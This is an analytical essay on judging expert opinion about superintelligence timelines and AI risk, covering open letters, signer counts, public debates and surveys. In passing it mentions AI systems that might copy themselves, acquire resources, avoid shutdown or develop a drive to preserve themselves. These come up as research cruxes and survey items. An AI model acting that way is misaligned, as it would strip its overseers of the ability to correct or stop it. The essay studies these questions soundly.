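An open letter lists only people who agree with its text, and that text may have little to do with when superintelligence will arrive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, hosts the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023. Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

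| Statement | What signers endorse | What the text contains about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Many leading companies aim to build it "in the coming decade" |
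| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" |

The pause letter had 31,810 signatures in early August 2026. It lists several worries, including propaganda and lost jobs, and gives no date for when the minds it mentions might "eventually" outsmart us. A person who expected superintelligence in 2090 but feared a flood of propaganda in 2024 had good reason to sign. We also can't assume that signers shared the organisers' reasoning, since the Institute warns in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations do not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

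Signing the extinction statement doesn't commit anyone to a view about when superintelligence will arrive. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and people can think it important to prepare for a pandemic without predicting when the next one will come. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signers by email or personal contact. They also label each signer as either an AI scientist or another notable figure, so any count of the "AI scientists" on the list depends on how they applied those labels. About 30 of the first 50 names are labelled as scientists, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic but not Sam Altman or Mira Murati of OpenAI.

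The superintelligence statement is about the right event, but the date in its preamble is the companies' goal, and people can sign without expecting the companies to meet it. The ban they ask for would last until its conditions are met, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could reasonably support it. Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which would be reasonable at any date.

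The number of signatures is uncertain. The superintelligence statement's page showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition by Ekō, a campaign group. About a week later, the Institute's page for the pause letter listed 134,015 for the statement. Either the number nearly doubled in a week or the two figures measure different things. The signers include Prince Harry, artists and religious leaders, so neither figure is a count of experts.

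*Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to a claim about timing, and its 1,171 signers as of 29 July 2026 all worked at AI companies. The letter says only that the companies believe they "could" be close to fully automating AI research. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the letter implies the companies are close, which is a natural reading, since there would otherwise be little hurry. Signers directly endorse a request for tools that would slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

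Signers' own remarks show how much people can disagree and still sign the same text. The list of names does not record these differences. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote that leading companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence, so he clearly counts as someone who thinks superintelligence is near. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow down.

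Ball's remark appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, where thezvi argues that the letter unmistakably shows that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon. He also praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. That wording weakens his argument, because the more easily doubters can sign, the less we can learn from a signature about what the signer expects. At most, we can infer that signers think rapid acceleration is likely enough to prepare for, and someone who gives it a 10% chance might agree with that.

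### Estimating how many people did not sign

*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because outsiders can roughly estimate how many people could have signed it. On the evening it came out, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at three companies with the number of employees on LinkedIn. thezvi reports his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
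| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The other 96% include people who disagreed with the letter, people who agreed but didn't want to sign, and people who hadn't heard of it yet. The list was still growing, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers as of 2 August.

These percentages cover employees in all roles, not just researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir made on its first day, includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. It also includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share for DeepMind alone is probably below 1.9%. Of the 1,134 people on the list at that point, 267 were anonymous. Anonymity may have encouraged honest people to sign, but readers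 cannot check who the anonymous signers are.

Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, but they weren't necessarily five times as likely to expect rapid progress. The figures would be the same if half the staff at each company expected it, about 20% of that half signed at Anthropic and 4% at Google, and no one else signed. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which presumably made it easier for their staff to do so. But OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and only 3.3% of its employees had signed, so a company's approval can't be the whole explanation.

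Anyone who adds up signatures from several letters will count some people twice. Five of the 20 names at the top of *Pacing the Frontier* are also among the first 50 on the extinction statement. Two of the five, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley and in 2026 as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. A reader who sorted signers by employer could easily mistake each for two people who agree, an academic and a company researcher.

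### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Some people count only the most eminent researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun ridicules claims that it has arrived, so people might count the three as two to one.

The three were answering different questions, and a lead of one would be weak evidence even if they had answered the same one. Hinton's 10% figure is for the chance that AI kills everyone. Bengio, in his comment on the 2025 statement, wrote that AI systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". Surpassing most individuals is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best, and something that "could" happen may still be unlikely.

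In November 2026, LeCun replied to Elon Musk that there are still no fully self-driving cars. That is a reason to doubt that superintelligence already exists, but it doesn't show how long we will have to wait for it. Elsewhere, LeCun has predicted human-level AI in about a decade. Bengio may be describing what might happen soon, while LeCun describes what he thinks is most likely. If so, they could nearly agree about dates and disagree mainly about danger.

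The result of such a count also depends on which honour or job qualifies someone as eminent. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a count of chief scientists might seem to favour the yes side heavily. Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows went heavily the other way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* points out that five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time signed the superintelligence statement, though they earned those distinctions for research rather than forecasting.

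### Three kinds of "no"

People who deny that superintelligence is near may mean that current methods won't produce it, that it is more than a few years away, or that it is many decades away. Informal counts usually combine these three views.

Researchers who say that current methods won't work, as most respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey did, have not given a date for superintelligence. Gary Marcus didn't give one either when he dismissed Schmidt's prediction about mathematics.

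Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, is among those who say "not within a few years". Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work, and calls this a good example of a long timeline. A 25-year-old choosing a career in 2026 would be 44 by then. She could reasonably ignore such automation in her choice if she did not expect it before 2090, when she would be 89.

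Suppose a newspaper quotes ten experts who expect superintelligence within five years and ten who say it isn't near. Of the second ten, four reject current methods without giving a date, four expect superintelligence in 10 to 20 years, and two expect it after 2100. The experts appear evenly split. If the newspaper had asked them about the next 20 years instead, 14 would have said yes, two would have said no, and the other four could have said either. A reader planning for the next 20 years would learn much more from that count, although the experts' views are the same in both.

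The meaning of "long timelines" has changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30. To show how bold short timelines once seemed, she cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, she says, industry leaders and traditional sceptics gave dates between three and 20 years away.

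A person can therefore move from one column to the other without changing their opinion. Someone who said in 2016 that advanced AI was 20 years away counted as having short timelines, but Erdil, who gave the same estimate in 2025, counts as having long ones. Comparing the number of "sceptics" in 2016 with the number today means comparing people who thought 20 years was too soon with people who think it is about right.

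Toner's range describes prominent people in the debate better than it describes experts in general. The AI Impacts date of 2042 for HLMI falls inside the range, but the medians from LEAP's 2026 survey imply even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, objects that long timelines have become short among people Toner knows in tech circles. The commenter describes a room full of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. One reply was "not in our lifetimes". The commenter concedes that the physicists may not know the latest AI systems, but it may instead be that people in tech don't know how hard physics is. The anecdote can't show which is true, but a tally of people who write about AI does leave out most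 of the scientists whose work superintelligence would have to surpass.

### What an informal count can establish

A list of names can show that at least some people hold a view, however many others refused to sign. Zhao's comment alone refutes the claim that no serious researcher thinks AI could soon exceed the best people. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that senior people at several competing companies see a real risk of AI progress accelerating beyond human control, because the text contains those words. A list of respected sceptics can likewise refute the claim that everyone who understands AI thinks superintelligence is near.

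Letters can also show people that others agree with them. The organisers of both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement give this as a purpose, which they call creating common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. A researcher who worried that she was alone may speak more freely once she sees a thousand names. This helps with coordination but makes the next letter harder to interpret, because more signatures may mean that people are more willing to speak rather than more convinced.

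### How to make a better informal count

A journalist or careful reader could do much better without running a large survey. They could start by using a published rule to settle the list of people before looking at their views. The list might contain the 50 most cited AI researchers, the chief scientists of the ten largest AI companies, and 40 academics drawn at random from the programme committees of major conferences. Anyone who disliked the mix could count each group separately.

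Everyone on the list should be judged on the same question, such as how likely they think it is that AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work will exist by 2035. Whoever does the counting should record each person's exact words and when they said them, because an opinion from before the language models of 2026 may be outdated. People who have said nothing relevant should stay on the list, marked as silent.

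Many well-known statements turn out not to answer the question. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is a good test. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and says that what we do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He sounds like a yes-sayer, but he is dating our opportunity to act rather than the arrival of superintelligence. Here is how he and five others might appear in the count:

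| Person | Date | Statement | At least even odds of superintelligence by 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | July 2026 | Companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric | Probably yes, though he gives no year |
| Yoshua Bengio | October 2025 | AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years | Unclear: lower bar, no probability |
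| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | The next two to ten years will determine whether we survive | Unclear: no date for superintelligence |
| Yann LeCun | November 2026 | There are still no fully self-driving cars | Unclear: no date |
| Dean Ball | July 2026 | He doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary | No answer |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | Median of 2045 for full automation of remote work | Probably no, since superintelligence could presumably do that work |

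Only two of these six have said enough for us to guess their answer, but a newspaper could easily have counted the six as three yes, two no and one undecided.

When people's views are missing or unclear, the remedy is to write to them. Suppose that, of 100 people on a list, 35 have publicly given superintelligence at least even odds by 2035, 15 have given it less, and 50 have said nothing usable. An ordinary tally would leave out the last 50 and give a figure of 70%, but the true share for the whole list could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

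Now suppose that 30 of the 50 reply when asked, nine saying yes and 21 saying no. The totals become 44 yes, 36 no and 20 silent, which narrows the range to between 44% and 64%. The replies also suggest how misleading the public statements were, since 70% of the people who spoke unprompted said yes, compared with 30% of those who had to be asked. If the 20 who never replied are like those who had to be asked, six of them would say yes, and the whole list would be split 50 to 50.

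## What public debate shows of the balance of arguments

Someone who can't find a trustworthy count of experts may instead try to judge which side is winning the public debate. They can easily mistake a side with many speakers, or many arguments, for one with strong arguments, because a thousand people may repeat a weak argument while hardly anybody notices one person's decisive one.

### When three arguments count as one

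Imagine an essay which argues that superintelligence will arrive within ten years because AI will soon write all software, make scientific discoveries unaided and take over AI research. All three arguments depend on the same assumption, that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. If a reader thinks this assumption has a 60% chance of being true, and that each argument has a 90% chance of holding up if it is, then each argument has a 54% chance of being sound.

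If the three arguments had separate premises, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.46³, or about 90%. Because they share a premise that has a 60% chance of being true, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 60%. Adding a hundred more arguments with the same premise could not raise it above 60%. Similarly, an essay might give three reasons for doubt: language models can't plan, can't reason reliably and can't learn on the job. If each reason assumes that nobody will soon find a better method, the chance that at least one is sound can't be higher than the chance that this assumption is true.

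*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches systematically for shared premises in remarks by leading AI optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. It groups each side's main arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships, then identifies the question each dispute depends on. Most of the disputes were about causes and predictions, not morality. The algorithm can reduce the number of premises to judge, but it doesn't assess whether they are true.

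### Motives on both sides

People who say that superintelligence is near often gain from being believed. An AI company is worth more if investors expect it to build superintelligence within a few years, and it can hire better researchers if they think they will make history. Its lobbyists can cite the prospect of an imminent breakthrough to argue for cheap electricity, or for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety researchers may distrust the companies but have a similar incentive, because donors are more likely to pay for preventing a disaster that seems close.

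People who say that superintelligence is not near have motives too. A professor who wrongly predicts it for 2030 will look more foolish than one who wrongly predicts slow progress, because many colleagues will have made the second mistake. Some academics also fear ridicule if they raise the subject. Others have a rival research programme to promote. LeCun, for example, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence and has founded a company to develop an alternative. Businesses that dislike regulation can say that dangerous AI is too distant to need laws. Researchers who study AI's present harms may lose attention and funding if governments start worrying about superintelligence instead.

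These motives don't show that anyone is insincere. LeCun may have founded his company because he thinks language models are a dead end, just as Dario Amodei may run Anthropic because he thinks powerful AI is close. A company may also have motives to argue both sides, telling investors that AGI is coming soon and legislators that it is too early to regulate.

### What a motive does to testimony

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chief executive would say superintelligence is near if it were, and an 80% chance that she would say so if it weren't. Her statement then multiplies the odds that it is near by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A reader who started at 20% should move to about 22%. The executive may be honest and well informed, but her statement is weak evidence because she would probably have made it even if superintelligence weren't near.

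If an expert gives an argument as well as her opinion, her motive has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. Anyone can check a published proof or rerun a public test, and the result doesn't depend on who proposed it. But her motive can affect which evidence she presents. She might accurately describe five tests on which an AI system did impressively and leave out ten on which it did badly. Readers who can't check the argument, or don't know what she left out, have to rely more on her testimony, so her motives matter more to them.

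One partial remedy is to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. The same executive has a 10% chance of saying that superintelligence is not near if it is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her saying so would halve the odds that it is near and lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 11%, a much larger change than her expected statement produced.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about their dangers. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He had little obvious reason to want his life's work to be dangerous, so his testimony deserves more weight than that of someone with a product to sell.

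A speaker's interest is often hard to identify. A company head who warns that AI could be catastrophic may frighten customers, but may also be advertising how powerful the product is. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, who called the excitement about AGI a form of "hypnosis". The remark may serve his company's interest even though it seems to talk down his own industry. Salesforce sells software to offices, and its customers might hesitate to sign long contracts if they expected AGI to replace that software.

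### Who stays silent

Most people who find an argument unpersuasive don't write a rebuttal. They have their own work to do, and a careful reply to a long essay can take weeks. The essay's supporters have more reason to write because they think the future is at stake. Over the years, the case that superintelligence is near may therefore become longer and more detailed than the case against it, even if most informed readers think superintelligence is not near.

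The lack of a published rebuttal is only weak evidence that no good one exists. The rebuttals that are published may not be the best, because the easiest objections to write are often the easiest to answer. A reader who sees advocates refute ten bad objections may be too impressed by their argument. The reader would learn more by asking a few unpersuaded experts which step of the argument they reject, and paying them to explain why.

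People who expect rapid progress may also keep quiet, particularly if they work at AI companies. They may have seen an unreleased model do something remarkable and be unable to say so, in which case outsiders will be too sceptical. But they may also know of expensive training runs that failed or methods that stopped working. Companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise successes and few to disclose failures, so what they keep secret may well be more disappointing than what they make public. The main exceptions are successes they hide to protect a lead over rivals or because the results seem dangerous.

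Outsiders can't tell which kind of secret is more common. Private knowledge probably matters most for forecasts of the next year or two, because companies usually release an impressive system before long. An employee who has seen next year's model has an advantage in predicting next year, but a much smaller one in predicting 2040. Her silence therefore distorts the debate about next year more than the debate about the 2040s.

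### False balance and AI in the news

Journalists can misrepresent a debate by treating its sides equally. The best-known evidence is *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which examined climate articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In about 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first. The problem later shrank. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) judged about 90% of the coverage accurate in newspapers from five countries between 2005 and 2019.

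Telling readers how many experts are on each side doesn't completely solve the problem. Derek Koehler (2016) ran experiments in which everyone saw how many members of an expert panel agreed or disagreed with a claim. People who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less difference between claims on which the experts nearly all agreed and claims on which they were divided. A memorable quotation from a lone dissenter apparently influences readers more than it should.

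Climate reporters could compare their articles with a scientific consensus, but nobody knows what the right balance would be for superintelligence. A reporter who quotes one person on each side may be exaggerating the support for either, depending on the predicted date and the definition of superintelligence, and the available surveys are too inconsistent to show which side is overrepresented.

Studies of AI coverage have found a different imbalance, in who gets to speak. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen and colleagues looked at 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That gives companies more influence over what readers learn, but an article about a new product needn't discuss superintelligence. The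 study also predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed.

### A headline about the average expert

The headline of Gizmodo's article about the LEAP panel, published in late 2025, sets big technology companies against "the average expert". According to the article, experts gave the companies' timeline only a 23% chance, but as LEAP's critics pointed out, 23% was the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. The article also treats several quite different claims as one timeline:

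| Source of the claim | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman | AGI "probably" developed | End of Donald Trump's term, in January 2029 |
| Elon Musk | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 |
| LEAP's rapid scenario | AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats any software engineer and independently develops cancer cures | End of 2030 |

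An expert could agree with Altman about AGI and still doubt that AI will be curing cancer by 2030. She could also think that Musk's first date is absurd and Amodei's is only slightly early. So her opinion of the rapid scenario doesn't show which company leaders she disagrees with, or by how much.

The comparison also sets the average of one group against the boldest members of another. Journalists quote company leaders when those leaders say something striking, whereas the LEAP figure is an average of cautious and excited panelists' answers. Comparing both groups' averages would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

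Some of the panelists' reasons don't contradict the leaders. One wrote that "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years", and another expected bottlenecks in parts of the economy that AI had not yet mastered. These are good reasons to think society will change slowly after AI becomes very capable, but weaker reasons to think AI won't become very capable.

Gizmodo also included material that points the other way. It reported that in 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but a Google system did so in July 2025. The same article could have run under the headline "Experts keep underestimating AI".

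### The Munk Debate of 2023

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3% against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

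The audience still supported the motion by nearly two to one, so each side could claim a victory. The swing is weak evidence of which side had the better arguments. Attendees reported that the voting page failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers asked for votes by email instead. If 500 people replied, chance would typically put the result off by about two points. Those who replied may also have differed from those who didn't.

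Side-switching also favours the team that starts with less support, because the other team has more supporters to lose. If 9% of each team's supporters had changed sides, the motion would have lost about six points and gained about three, a net loss of three. That matches the official result, so the two teams may have been equally persuasive.

Munk Debates (2023) claimed that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3% was the swing, which is the difference between the shares of the audience that moved each way. If 13% had moved against the motion and 10% towards it, the swing would still have been 3%, even though 23% of the audience had changed sides.

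The debate was also about danger, and the two teams weren't divided by their views on timing. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought important pieces were missing, and he argued that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. Bengio thought superhuman AI might take five to 20 years, and said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind after years of believing it was far off. If the motion had been that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, LeCun might have argued for the other side.

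An audience at Harvard University moved the other way in March 2026, after hearing a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, of 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

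Newcomers may have changed their estimates because the arguments were good, or because a skilled advocate presented them with no opponent of equal standing on stage. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The experts had presumably heard the arguments already, so their estimates might not have changed even if the arguments were sound. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper themselves, acknowledge that ten experts are too few to support firm conclusions.

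### Eight weeks of argument

An evening's debate leaves little time to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that half of the participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical.

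Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two subject experts. The organisers chose them from people who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and the background reading for the sceptics. Its recommendations could have affected which version of the concerned case the sceptics heard, though the foundation presumably wanted a strong one.

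The participants argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most would have an answer by 2030.

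At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

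The organisers also estimated how much resolving each crux would be expected to narrow the gap between opponents. For the median pair, one from each side, that gap was 22.7 percentage points. The near-term crux that narrowed it most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap to 21.48 points on average, or by about 5%.

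The reduction is so small partly because a crux can narrow a disagreement on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is to happen. Take a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%, and suppose that both see a 20% chance of METR finding such an AI:

| Result | Concerned person's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds one (20% chance) | 45% | 4% | 41 |
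| METR doesn't (80% chance) | 20% | 0.25% | 19.75 |

The average gap afterwards is 0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 19.75, or 24 points, the same as before. Both people would learn something important, but they wouldn't expect their views to end up any closer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction. If that is typical, we shouldn't expect the next few years to settle much of the argument.

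The two groups understood each other's arguments well but had different starting points. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants noted that less intelligent species have often died out after more intelligent ones arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the sceptics did, who wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. People in both groups said they would learn a great deal if their own peers changed their minds, so their opinions were not fully independent even after weeks of debate.

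The organisers picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably the hardest to persuade, so the results don't show that most people would be equally stubborn. A group that started out undecided would be a better test of which arguments were stronger.

The sceptics, like the concerned group, generally expected advanced AI this century. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics gave a median year of 2450 and the concerned group 2045. A journalist could describe the groups as agreeing about the arrival of powerful AI or as disagreeing by 405 years about its consequences. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk,"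 so it would also be a mistake to count the sceptics as people who think AI risk is negligible.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out which beliefs underlie experts' views on AI risk. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which is closer to superintelligence than most definitions of AGI.

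The statements in the survey came from 42 interviews with AI experts about the standard arguments for AI risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract their objections, then turned the main ones into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This method can record the objections of people who would never have published a rebuttal.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
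|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were at most ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme where Field was working. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so the percentages for the whole group are uncertain too.

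Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think it will have no goals of its own, we can switch it off and the risks are overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who gives three objections from the first cluster may be expressing one underlying belief, that AI will remain a tool. If so, the three objections should count for little more than one.

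However, many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. While 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Those people may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as someone using AI to make a weapon. The first statement also doesn't mention a year, so we can't infer from the 42% when respondents expect AGI.

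The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field suggests explaining such concepts more clearly to researchers. But people who find a worry implausible have little reason to study it, so their doubts may have caused their ignorance rather than the reverse. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on these arguments and could summarise them well, yet their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points.
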